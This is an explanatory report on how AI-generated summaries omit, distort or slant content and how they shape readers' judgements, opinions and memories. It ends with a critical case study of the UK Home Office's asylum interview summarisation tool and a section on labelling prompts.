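They analysed 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Three language models voted on whether each summary was framed. Experts labelled 320 of the summaries as a check, and their kappa with the majority vote was 0.62. Of the summaries that the models called framed, the experts agreed on 77.8%. They also found framing in 16.3% of those that the models called unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures as weights:

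framing rate = (1/n) × Σ w, where w = 0.778 if the models voted "framed" and 0.163 if they voted "not framed"

If the models call 40 of 100 summaries framed, the estimated rate is (40 × 0.778 + 60 × 0.163) / 100, or about 41%. The estimate always falls between 16.3% and 77.8%, so it makes systems look more alike than the raw votes do.

On this measure, people framed 31% of their summaries of health and science news and about 53% of those on politics. Many of the larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, exceeded both figures. The experts had labelled only model-written summaries, so the same weights may not suit human ones. The measure also does not compare a summary with its article, so a summary that faithfully repeats an article's slant counts as framed.

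### Checking whether a summary is faithful

A common way to check a summary is to compare it with its source claim by claim. A person or a program splits the summary into single statements and looks for support for each one in the source. If the source supports nine out of ten, the summary scores 0.9. This method finds invented content but not omissions.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to list the claims in an article and then check whether the summary supports each one. The score depends on which model makes the list. GPT-4o found an average of 22 claims per article, and a smaller model, Gemma-27b, found 14. A summary that covered 12 claims would score 55% against a list of 22 and 86% against a list of 14.

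A simpler method compares only names, dates and numbers. In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026), an item counts as invented if it is in the model's summary but in neither the source nor a human reference summary. It counts as omitted if it is in the reference but not in the model's summary. This method will catch a wrong percentage but not a change from "may" to "does". To catch lost caveats, *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a model answer specific questions, such as whether the summary presents a hypothesis as an established fact.

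*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary omits a fact by altering that fact in the source and measuring how strongly the summary depends on it. In an experiment with Falcon-7B, an older model, the method scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A human audit can check for all four faults, but only if the auditors read the source. To avoid that work, developers often use model graders, which are language models that score summaries or choose the better of two. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), however, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly at spotting summary sentences that changed the meaning of a conversation, perhaps because they accept such changes more often than people do.

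Graders may also favour text that a model wrote. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models choose between a summary by a person and one by a model. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the grader chose the same summary both times. The graders rarely chose the human summary. Most preferred the model's summary more often when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one, even if a much weaker model had written it. Fang and colleagues did not have people judge the same pairs, so the model summaries may have been better in some cases.

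Larger graders with clearer instructions produced the opposite result. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had five leading models rank summaries and score them separately for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. The researchers excluded the scores that each model gave its own summaries. Human summaries beat each model's in 70 to 95% of comparisons. Any remaining bias towards model-written text is unlikely to explain this result, because it would have favoured the models' summaries. A team that uses a model grader can check it for bias by mixing in human summaries of known quality.

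### Which faults have become rarer?

Models now invent content less often, at least when the source is short and simple. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting invented content, replaced its public test in 2025 because the best models all had similarly high scores. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without inventing or distorting anything.

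Models still add unsupported content to summaries of long, difficult documents. Vectara's new test has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, including technical manuals. Its detector found unsupported content in 13.6% of summaries by Gemini 3 Pro and in more than 10% of those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate was only 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, so the most capable model does not necessarily write the most faithful summaries.

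Omissions show no similar improvement. On the questions about cancer papers, GPT-5 made 67 omissions, and the smaller models tested left out less than the larger ones.

Liu and colleagues also had people rate human summaries and summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, without telling them who had written each one. The raters ranked the human summary higher in 66 to 90% of comparisons. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored slightly higher for coherence. An analyst without the source could miss the models' weaknesses, because they can judge how well a summary reads but not what is missing.

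Larger models also change certainty in their summaries. In the news task, the rate of these changes was 75% for the smallest Claude model and 56% for the largest, but the smallest and largest GPT models had similar rates, at 44% and 46%. It is unclear whether tone and framing have improved, because Alessa and colleagues tested older systems, as did Pastorino and Moosavi.

### How well do the fixes work?

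The easiest fix is a better prompt. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the rate of changes in certainty from 64.3% to 41.9% when models rewrote findings as news, and from 50.6% to 40.1% when they paraphrased them. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but the certainty of many sentences still changed. Since the general request for accuracy backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, it is probably better for a prompt to name the specific fault.

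Developers can also lower the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The evidence conflicts on whether this helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased changes in certainty by 9 to 20%, mostly by making claims sound more certain. The two studies covered different models and faults, so a team would have to test the setting on its own material.

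Summarising section by section makes the model give space to every part of a document. Alessa and colleagues split each source into three parts, had the model summarise each in a third of the total length, and joined the results. When Llama 3 8B summarised Amazon reviews this way, the summaries covered more of the source, as measured by their average similarity to the three parts, which rose from 0.843 to 0.910. But the coverage was no more even, as the opening-bias rate rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. The tone also changed slightly more often.

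Another approach is to attach a source reference to each claim. An analyst who doubts that a trial halved the number of burst mains can then open the cited reply instead of searching through a hundred. This helps with invented and overgeneralised claims if the analyst opens the reference and it leads to the right passage, but it does not help with omissions.

Extracts copy sentences from the source instead of paraphrasing them, so they can't add a false number or drop a "may" from a sentence. A copied sentence can still mislead, as "Most residents liked the meters" would if it were the only sentence taken from the water company's reply. The argument for references and extracts is based more on this kind of reasoning than on measured effects.

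Lin and colleagues' program supplements a paraphrased summary with extracts, listing the original sentences that the summary seems to have missed. Checking one summary takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents. But the program was trained to identify what matters using thousands of summaries that doctors had already written, and a ministry consulting on a new subject is unlikely to have a similar archive.

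## How does a summary change the judgement of its reader?

A summary can change what its reader decides even if it is accurate, and a flaw does no damage if the reader notices it. Researchers therefore give people summaries and measure what those readers remember, believe or choose. Some studies use accurate summaries to measure what people gain or lose by reading the short version. Others deliberately add an error or a slant to measure how much harm it can do, but they don't measure how often models produce such faults.

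### Judging documents from summaries

Developers of search engines need people to judge whether a document answers a query, which is slow work. One round of TREC, a long-running programme for testing search systems, typically occupies six trained assessors full time for several weeks, according to Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*. They cite a crowdsourcing experiment in which assessors who read summaries worked more efficiently and lost little accuracy. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) cites similar research, in which machine-generated information about a document helped crowdworkers judge it more efficiently.

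A shorter text does not always save time. *Hear Me Out* (2023) cites two studies that found no significant correlation between a document's length and the time people took to judge it. It also cites one in which assessors were more likely to call longer documents relevant. If length itself sways people, shortening every document could lead them to judge fewer documents relevant, even when the summaries keep the answers.

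In their own experiment, Mohtadi and colleagues used language models as the assessors. GPT-4o summarised each text in about 80 or 120 tokens. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, then judged relevance from either the summary or the full text, and their judgements were compared with those of people who had read the full text. On the newest of three collections, GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was 0.40 with both the full texts and the 80-token summaries. Llama's fell from 0.38 with the full texts to 0.10 with the summaries. The same summaries affected the two models very differently, so a good result with one group of people may not hold for another.

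Relevance is also easy to judge from a summary, because the assessor knows the question in advance and a single sentence may answer it. But the ministry's analysts have to decide which objections matter, and may need the unusual details that a summary leaves out.

### Better recall and shifted opinions

Accurate summaries can help people learn. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 193 US adults read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Some read a 500-word text by ChatGPT and others read a text adapted from a blog post by experts. Those who read ChatGPT's text answered more factual questions correctly. The gap between the two groups' average scores was 0.48 times the typical spread of individual scores (Cohen's d = 0.48). If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of ChatGPT's text did better than about 68% of the other group.

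That comparison favoured ChatGPT, because the researchers had given it the test questions and answers to make sure its text covered them. They removed this advantage in a second experiment, with 1,912 people and two historical events. GPT-4o wrote its summaries without seeing the questions, the Wikipedia articles were edited to a similar length, and every text contained the answers. The effect was again 0.48. People did just as well when they knew a model had written the text. The AI texts had shorter sentences and scored as more readable, which may explain the result, but there were too few texts to be sure. People took the test straight after reading, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

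*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect on readers' opinions. It appears to describe the same experiment, since the number of participants, the four kinds of text and the two events are the same. To get slanted summaries, the researchers first gave GPT-4o a set of liberal or conservative answers to survey questions as if they were its own. The summaries remained factually accurate. Readers then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

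| Text | Average opinion | Cohen's d compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Summaries with a liberal slant shifted the judgements of liberals, moderates and conservatives, while those with a conservative slant had a significant effect only on conservatives. The ordinary summaries had no significant effect on any of the three groups separately. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects modest but thinks they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts, which the experiment did not test.

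People who read the slanted summaries also remembered more facts than those who read Wikipedia, so a quiz on the facts would not reveal the slant. An analyst could answer every factual question about a consultation correctly and still have adopted the summary's view of it.

It is less clear whether labelling the text as written by a model would protect people's opinions. Karell and colleagues found that labels made no significant difference to recall, but in their main results Shu and colleagues do not separate the opinions of people who saw a label from those of people who did not.

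Models can also influence choices by accident. Alessa and colleagues had assumed that changes in tone affect readers' decisions, and UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a test of this on people. Participants were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The researchers attribute this to positive framing that the models added. The test is more informative about everyday use than an experiment with planted errors, but it does not show which purchases people would have regretted.

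### Before or after the source

Amazon puts a model's summary of customer reviews above the reviews themselves. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this position matters. They asked 278 US adults to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Everyone first read the seller's description. Some then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, while others read the reviews before the summary. After each step, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales.

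The researchers rewrote Amazon's real summaries to be wholly positive or wholly negative. For instance, the camera's autofocus is fast in the positive version and slow in the negative one. The reviews were also either all favourable or all unfavourable, and they contradicted the summary for half of the products.

On average, a summary moved people's ratings of a product by 0.64 points in its own direction. The coefficients that Wang and colleagues report imply very different shifts for the four combinations of tone and position:

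| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative summary** | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| **Positive summary** | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Negative summaries may have had more effect partly because ratings had more room to fall than to rise. Someone who gives a product 4 out of 5 after reading the seller's description can lower that rating by three points but raise it by only one.

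Reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people left their rating of the product unchanged after reading 46% of the summaries but only 23% of the sets of reviews. So people who started with a misleading summary often corrected their view once they saw the reviews.

However, siding with the reviews is not always wise. A careful buyer would give more weight to an honest summary of 500 reviews than to four reviews picked from one end of the scale, because the summary is better evidence. No rating in the experiment was right or wrong, so the results measure influence rather than error.

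People were also poor at identifying what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had moved their rating more, and in about 5% the reverse happened. This suggests that asking staff whether a summary affected them is a weak test of whether it did, although "helpful" and "influential" do not mean quite the same thing.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment with search results on four public issues, in which the summaries stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read one moved towards its position in their attitudes, intentions and support for policies. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle, but intentions and support for policies did not.

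In daily life, many people may never read the source that could correct them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis that found Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared. Everyone in the shopping experiment saw the reviews, so the experiment may understate how much summaries influence real shoppers.

The ministry's analysts could read a few replies from each batch before opening the summary. The selection should be random, because a few striking replies could mislead the analysts as badly as a poor summary could.

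### Summaries of a disagreement

Suppose 90 replies in a batch oppose a higher charge for garden hosepipes and 10 support it. The sentence "Some respondents oppose the charge, while others support it" is true, but it would also be true of an even split.

In a study of 144 people, *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) compared written summaries of simulated social media threads with the percentages of commenters who agreed or disagreed. The written summaries led people to see polarised threads as balanced, according to Wang and colleagues. They also made people less likely to change their opinions, according to CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, a review of the paper. The percentages instead drew people towards the majority view.

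The percentages are probably still worth giving for a consultation, since an analyst who mistakes a 90–10 split for an even one has misunderstood the replies. But a consultation is not a vote, and the 10% in support may have the better argument. A figure of 90% against could discourage an analyst from looking for it.

*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which people could join simulated discussions. Those who saw AI summaries wrote better comments that were not systematically more hostile. They also engaged less with the threads, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary. Whether this is a loss depends on the purpose. If the ministry asks ten analysts for independent opinions and gives them all the same summary, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it looks.

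### Remembering an event after reading about it

The analysts have never read most of the replies, so a summary can't distort their memory of those replies. Doctors, police officers and people in meetings often read a model's account of something they saw or heard, so they seem well placed to catch its mistakes.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether an inaccurate summary can change what its reader remembers. Participants watched a 25-second animation in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The car approaches a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary of the clip, which for some of them named the wrong sign, and then took a memory test.

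Among people whose summary gave the correct sign, 83.6% chose the correct sign in the test, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary gave the wrong one. There were only two options, so the second group did worse than random guessing. The figures fit the explanation that about 46% of the second group adopted the wrong sign from the summary and the rest answered as accurately as the first group. But everyone had read about the sign shortly before the test, so the 83.6% does not measure unaided memory. The correct summary probably reminded some people of what they had seen, in which case the gap of 39 percentage points overstates the harm done by the wrong summary.

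*Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Khusainov, 2026) is a Russian report on the study, which analysed data from 328 US adults recruited online. The researchers told some of them that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among those whose summary gave the wrong sign, 46.3% of the first group and 43.4% of the second answered the question about the sign correctly, which is not a significant difference. Neither trust in AI nor frequent use of chatbots had a significant effect. On the other 11 questions, participants were right 91.4% of the time on average, so they had not simply forgotten the clip.

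SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) explains that the researchers introduced the wrong sign deliberately, by editing text written by ChatGPT to fit the other version of the clip. Sim and colleagues separately asked ChatGPT and Gemini to summarise the clips, and 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The two findings should not be combined, because nobody tested whether people who read a summary without the collision forget that it happened, and a collision is much harder to forget than a road sign.

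The effect also occurs without AI. SmarterArticles describes experiments from 1978 in which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues showed 1,242 people slides of an accident and then misled some of them about the same two signs. The misled people were less accurate too, and their accuracy fell further when the false information came just before the test rather than right after the slides.

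That timing may help to explain a weaker result for summaries in an experiment at MIT. Participants there had only just read the article they were tested on, whereas Sim and colleagues' participants had watched the clip a day or more earlier. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that the MIT participants read a news article and did a short unrelated task. There were five groups of 36 people. One had no contact with AI, two read an honest or a deliberately misleading summary by GPT-4o, and two discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot. *Slip through the chat* reports that the misleading chatbot made false memories 2.92 times as likely as reading the article alone, and that its effect was very different from the misleading summary's. Still, Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe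 it* reports that people given misleading summaries or chats retained less of the true information and were less confident about what they did recall.

### Which explanations does the evidence support?

The evidence that order has an effect is strong, because Wang and colleagues randomly assigned people to read the summary before or after the reviews. But an early impression can also shift later judgements in the opposite direction. *Hear Me Out* cites a study in which people who began with irrelevant documents gave higher relevance scores overall than people who began with relevant ones, apparently because the poor documents made later ones look better. Similarly, an analyst who starts with a summary of mild complaints might overestimate how serious the next batch is.

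People may judge from only the part of the material that the summary shows them. This selective exposure would explain the purchases in San Diego and the apparent balance of the polarised threads, but neither experiment isolates it, because a summary also changes the wording and tone of what it keeps. There is more direct evidence that people read less of the source, but it concerns clicks and comments, and we can only guess how many bad decisions result.

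It is also unclear whether the wrong summary replaced people's memory of the sign. Some people may never have noticed the sign, or may have been unsure about it, and relied on the most recent account they had. The result is the same if they then sign a statement, but asking people what they remember seeing and what they only read could still help those who were merely unsure.

### Do the results apply to trained professionals?

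Most of these participants were members of the public, often recruited online and paid small sums, such as the $2.50 Wang and colleagues paid for about ten minutes. They had little reason to doubt the text, and those in the memory experiment could not replay the clip. Professionals know their subject, answer for their decisions and can often return to the source, so they should be better at spotting an implausible claim.

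Experts can still be swayed, as the experienced programmers who relied on CriticGPT's comments were. Training gives little protection against a plausible mistake about a detail. For example, knowing medicine does not help a doctor remember whether a patient mentioned the left knee or the right. In Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), Eiger worries that police departments may be using video summaries without rigorous testing. An officer could reduce the risk by writing down what they remember before reading the model's account.

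The encouraging results may not fully carry over to experts either. Crowdworkers lost little accuracy when they judged relevance from summaries, but experts may lose more, because much of their advantage comes from noticing details in the source that others would miss, and a summary may leave those out. Experts also read hundreds of summaries. They might learn where a model tends to go wrong, or stop checking after a long run of good ones.

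The size of an effect in shoppers or crowdworkers is a poor guide to its size in an office, although it is often plausible that the direction is the same. A department can measure the effect on its own staff by giving some of them summaries and others the full source for the same cases, then comparing both groups' decisions with labels that experts agreed on after reading only the full source.

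## What happened when asylum caseworkers were given summaries?

Since April 2026, caseworkers who decide asylum claims for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, have had a tool that summarises claimants' interviews. The Home Office tested it in 2024 and concluded that it had no effect on the quality of decisions. But in that test, specialists read every summary and withdrew the ones they found faulty before caseworkers saw them.

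### The decision and the tool

A refugee is someone with a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. To decide whether a claimant qualifies, a caseworker examines what the claimant said at interview and information about the country they fled. The law requires the caseworker to look at all the material facts, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, commissioned from three barristers.

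The interview transcript can run to more than 50 pages. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to write a short summary of it. Caseworkers use the summary to get to know a case or remind themselves of one. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers questions about the Home Office's notes on each country.

Suppose a claimant says on page 6 that police held her for two days after a protest, and on page 31 that officers came to her parents' house looking for her after she had left the country. The visit suggests that the police still want her. If a summary mentions only the detention, a caseworker may miss the visit and conclude that she can safely go home, even though nothing in the summary is false.

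### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot with two eight-week phases in two decision-making units, which the Home Office chose because they were available. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers had summaries and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had them and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged their own work on 334 cases with summaries and 95 without.

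Caseworkers with the tool spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript, a 32% reduction. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

Technical specialists checked the summaries for accuracy before any caseworker saw them. They withdrew 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This may have exaggerated the time saved. If long or confusing interviews were more likely to produce faulty summaries, the test group lost some of its slowest cases and the comparison group did not. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that it is unknown whether the faults were more common for some nationalities or languages, or in complex cases.

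Of the 60 caseworkers who had summaries in the first phase, 26 answered a survey. About 77% felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, and 65% wanted to keep using the tool. Only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in the information it gave. Critics and ministers have both since quoted the 23% figure, but it represents about six people. The second survey drew only six replies, so the Home Office left it out.

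Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript its information came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a statement in the summary therefore had to search the whole transcript for it.

### Did the summaries affect decisions?

The Home Office begins its evaluation by reporting that the tool "did not appear" to affect the quality of decisions, but in the conclusion it states that the tool did not affect quality. The pilot supports only the more cautious claim, and only for summaries that a specialist has approved.

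The pilot is a reasonable small test of a service in which specialists read every summary first, and it found no obvious harm. But the saving of 23 minutes does not account for the time specialists would have to spend on each case. The pilot also cannot show what happens when a caseworker receives one of the 9%.

To compare the decisions, the Home Office reviewed a sample from each group using Calibre, its system for recording quality checks. It found that similar proportions were "sustained", but published neither the proportions nor the number of decisions it had sampled. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, explains how Calibre scores work. Tuckett is the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, and the report gives these results for the main adult units in the year to October 2025:

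| Score | What the checker found | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **QS1** | Less than 20% minor errors | 39% |
| **QS2** | 20% or more minor errors | 15% |
| **QS3** | At least one significant error | 23% |
| **QS4** | At least one fail error, but the outcome is probably correct | 18% |
| **QS5** | At least one fail error, and the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | 6% |

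The Home Office counts the top two scores as satisfactory, so just over half of decisions met its standard. If "sustained" means satisfactory, the pilot was too small to detect any but a large effect. Even if the Home Office had checked all 334 decisions in one group and all 95 in the other, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 11 percentage points. It checked only a sample, so the real margin was wider. If the tool had made one decision in 20 unsatisfactory, the check would probably have missed it.

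The scores are also unreliable. For the same 12 months, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers are supposed to review the work of the specialists who do the checking. Some units were not doing these reviews, and only 38% of the reviews on decisions had a satisfactory result.

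The Home Office adds that no checker blamed the tool when a decision failed. But a checker who sees that a decision takes no account of the police visit to the parents' house cannot tell from the decision whether the summary left it out or the caseworker overlooked it. In cases decided before the tool's general release, Tuckett's inspectors had found caseworkers who explored important facts inadequately or assessed them poorly. An omission in a summary would lead to the same kind of mistake, so checkers would find it hard to recognise the mistake as the tool's fault.

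The Home Office assessed whether users relied on the tool too much by asking them. None of the 11 caseworkers it interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so, since it did not replace any stage of the process. Interviews are useful for learning how people use a tool, and the missing references came up in these, but they are poor evidence about influence because people often misjudge what has swayed them, as the shoppers in Wang and colleagues' experiment did.

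The caseworkers also had little chance to over-rely on wrong summaries, because the specialists had removed the ones they knew to be wrong. A better test would use closed cases, so that no claimant could be harmed. Researchers would give some caseworkers a summary with an important fact missing and others only the transcript, then count how many in each group used that fact in their decision.

### Rollout without the pilot's checks

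Ministers relied on the pilot when they defended the tool in Parliament. In March 2026, Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, cited the time savings and said that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace" any part of the decision (Norris 2026, *Asylum*). When an MP asked about error rates in April, Norris repeated the pilot's figures and added that a Cabinet Office evaluation team had agreed the methods.

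On 28 April, Norris said in one answer that the tool had gone live the day before, and in another that it was not yet operational.

The main defence is that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. Norris also pointed out that the Home Office's quality checks ask whether the caseworker considered every document. If caseworkers follow the rule, an omission in the summary should matter much less, because they will still read the missing fact in the evidence.

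Illingworth (2026) objects in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, so summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the transcripts. This is slightly overstated, because a summary may also help a caseworker read the transcript faster or avoid rereading all of it after a break. But the pilot's published results do not show how much of each transcript caseworkers still read.

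Caseworkers have reasons to skip some of the reading. In a July 2025 survey of caseworkers, Tuckett's inspectors found that 84% thought senior managers prioritised quantity, and 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Alsherif and Deen write in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to verify the tool's output against the source. Even a caseworker who reads both the summary and the source may not notice that they differ.

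After the rollout, Home Office experts checked only a sample of summaries. In October 2026, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported a higher error rate in this sample than in the pilot. The group had spent six months collecting answers and letters from ministers, along with replies to freedom of information requests.

Illingworth gives the counts and links them to one of these requests. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. The Electronic Immigration Network, a source of immigration law news, gives the same total and percentage in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Summaries that failed or that a checker had flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. Those 30 were 15% of the whole sample.

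| | Pilot, 2024 | After rollout, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Summaries checked** | All | 203 |
| **Reasons to fail a summary** | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a consistency score of 2 or below |
| **Failure rate** | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% after the second |

If the second review was more careful, 15% is probably the better figure. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error is about five points.

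It is still hard to say how much worse the summaries became, because the reasons for failing them changed. Illingworth explains that the new form includes a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score cannot fail a summary. The summary of the woman's interview might have failed in the pilot and passed in 2026, unless the checker decided that the omission made it useless. But a summary with no mistakes can now fail for being unhelpful.

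Open Rights Group also reports that the experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced in those four months. This figure depends on Illingworth's estimate of 70,000 cases, which is a monthly average of 17,515 multiplied by four. Illingworth notes that the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The estimate looks high, since Tuckett reports that the entire queue for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 cases in November 2025.

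A random sample of 203 summaries estimates the error rate about equally well whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000, so the percentage checked matters less than it seems to. But checking a sample does not protect the claimants whose summaries nobody checked. If 15% of those summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers would have received the unfit ones without any warning.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, but Illingworth found that it had received only seven reports in four months. If anywhere near 15% of summaries are faulty, caseworkers either missed most of the faults or did not report them.

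### How much weight do the criticisms deserve?

Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. It also commissioned the legal opinion, and Alsherif works there, so these sources are not independent of each other. The group says in its report that the summaries have no quality assurance, which seems inconsistent with the 203 checks the report describes. However, the failure rates come from the Home Office's own experts.

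The group's figures on speed are less persuasive. According to EIN, the group found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer first decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. These figures cast doubt on any claim that the tool has transformed the system, but they do not show that it slows anyone down, because the queue had become shorter and, according to Tuckett, caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% in the year to May 2025.

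The Home Office published its pilot results even though some were unflattering, and recommended fixing the tool's limitations and monitoring it closely during any rollout. It can also fairly argue that caseworkers make many mistakes without the tool. Someone who has to absorb 50 pages under pressure may forget a fact that a good summary would have reminded them of.

Taking the approved tool away might also lead some staff to use general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot instead. Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that staff had used these inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters.

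These arguments would be stronger if the Home Office had repeated its comparison of decisions under normal working conditions and with unchecked summaries. In April, Norris said that Home Office analysts planned further evaluations. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit, but reports that the Home Office has no plans for one.

### What claimants and the public can see

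The claimant is usually the person best able to spot an omission. The woman in the example would see at once that the summary leaves out the visit to her parents' house, while the caseworker may have no reason to look for it. Illingworth notes that claimants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. They also do not learn that the tool exists. Norris explained that the Home Office does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that using AI has not changed this.

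EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that barristers think the Home Office's use of AI summaries is probably unlawful. They argue that a caseworker who relies on a summary may overlook evidence that the law requires them to consider, or may decide the claim on a mistaken fact. They also argue that because so much is at stake, fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants that it uses AI and to show them the summaries, which claimants are well placed to correct.

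This is legal advice to a campaign group, not a court ruling. The Home Office could reply that the caseworker bases the decision on the transcript, which the claimant can already correct. The strength of that reply depends on whether caseworkers read the whole transcript.

Outsiders also have little information to judge the tool by. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office has refused to release the prompt, so nobody outside can check whether it includes an instruction to keep details such as dates of detention or threats to relatives. Tapp (2026) said in *Asylum* in April that the department intended to publish its updated equality assessments only after the rollout, and had not confirmed whether it would publish its data protection assessments. Neither tool is on the government's public register of algorithms. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's official explanation, which is that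 it is completing the records retrospectively.

The Home Office has published no operating procedure for either of its asylum tools, according to Alsherif and Deen, so claimants and their lawyers have to work out the rules from parliamentary answers. Some courts have been more open about their rules for judges. Salyzyn (2026), in *Summarize This?*, reports that several Quebec courts released guidelines on judges' use of AI in September 2026, and that the Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidelines on AI in Canadian courts the following month.

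## How are human labels turned into instructions for a model?

A labelling prompt has to set out the human judgement that the model applies to every new case. The ministry's ten analysts, who have labelled 1,000 replies to the consultation, can write the whole prompt themselves or have a model write most of it.

### Labelled examples in the prompt

The analysts write the least when they paste a few labelled replies into the prompt and ask the model to label the next one. AI researchers call this few-shot prompting. The analysts don't state a rule, so the model has to infer from the examples what they mean by "company profits".

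A fixed set of examples will suit some replies badly. Liu and Shi (2024), in *PoliPrompt*, had a program choose different examples for each new text. The program first grouped all the texts by meaning, and a person labelled the most typical text in each group, usually fewer than 100 in total. For each new text, the program then picks a handful of these, one at a time, by the highest score:

score = λ × (similarity to the new text) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to an example already picked)

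The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between relevance and variety. Suppose a new reply complains about a doubled bill, λ is 0.5, and the program has already picked a reply about rising bills. A near copy of the picked reply has a similarity of 0.85 to the new reply and 0.95 to the picked one, so it scores 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.05. A reply about both bills and dividends has a similarity of 0.6 to the new reply and 0.2 to the picked one, so it scores 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The program adds this second reply to the prompt, where it is more useful than a near copy would be.

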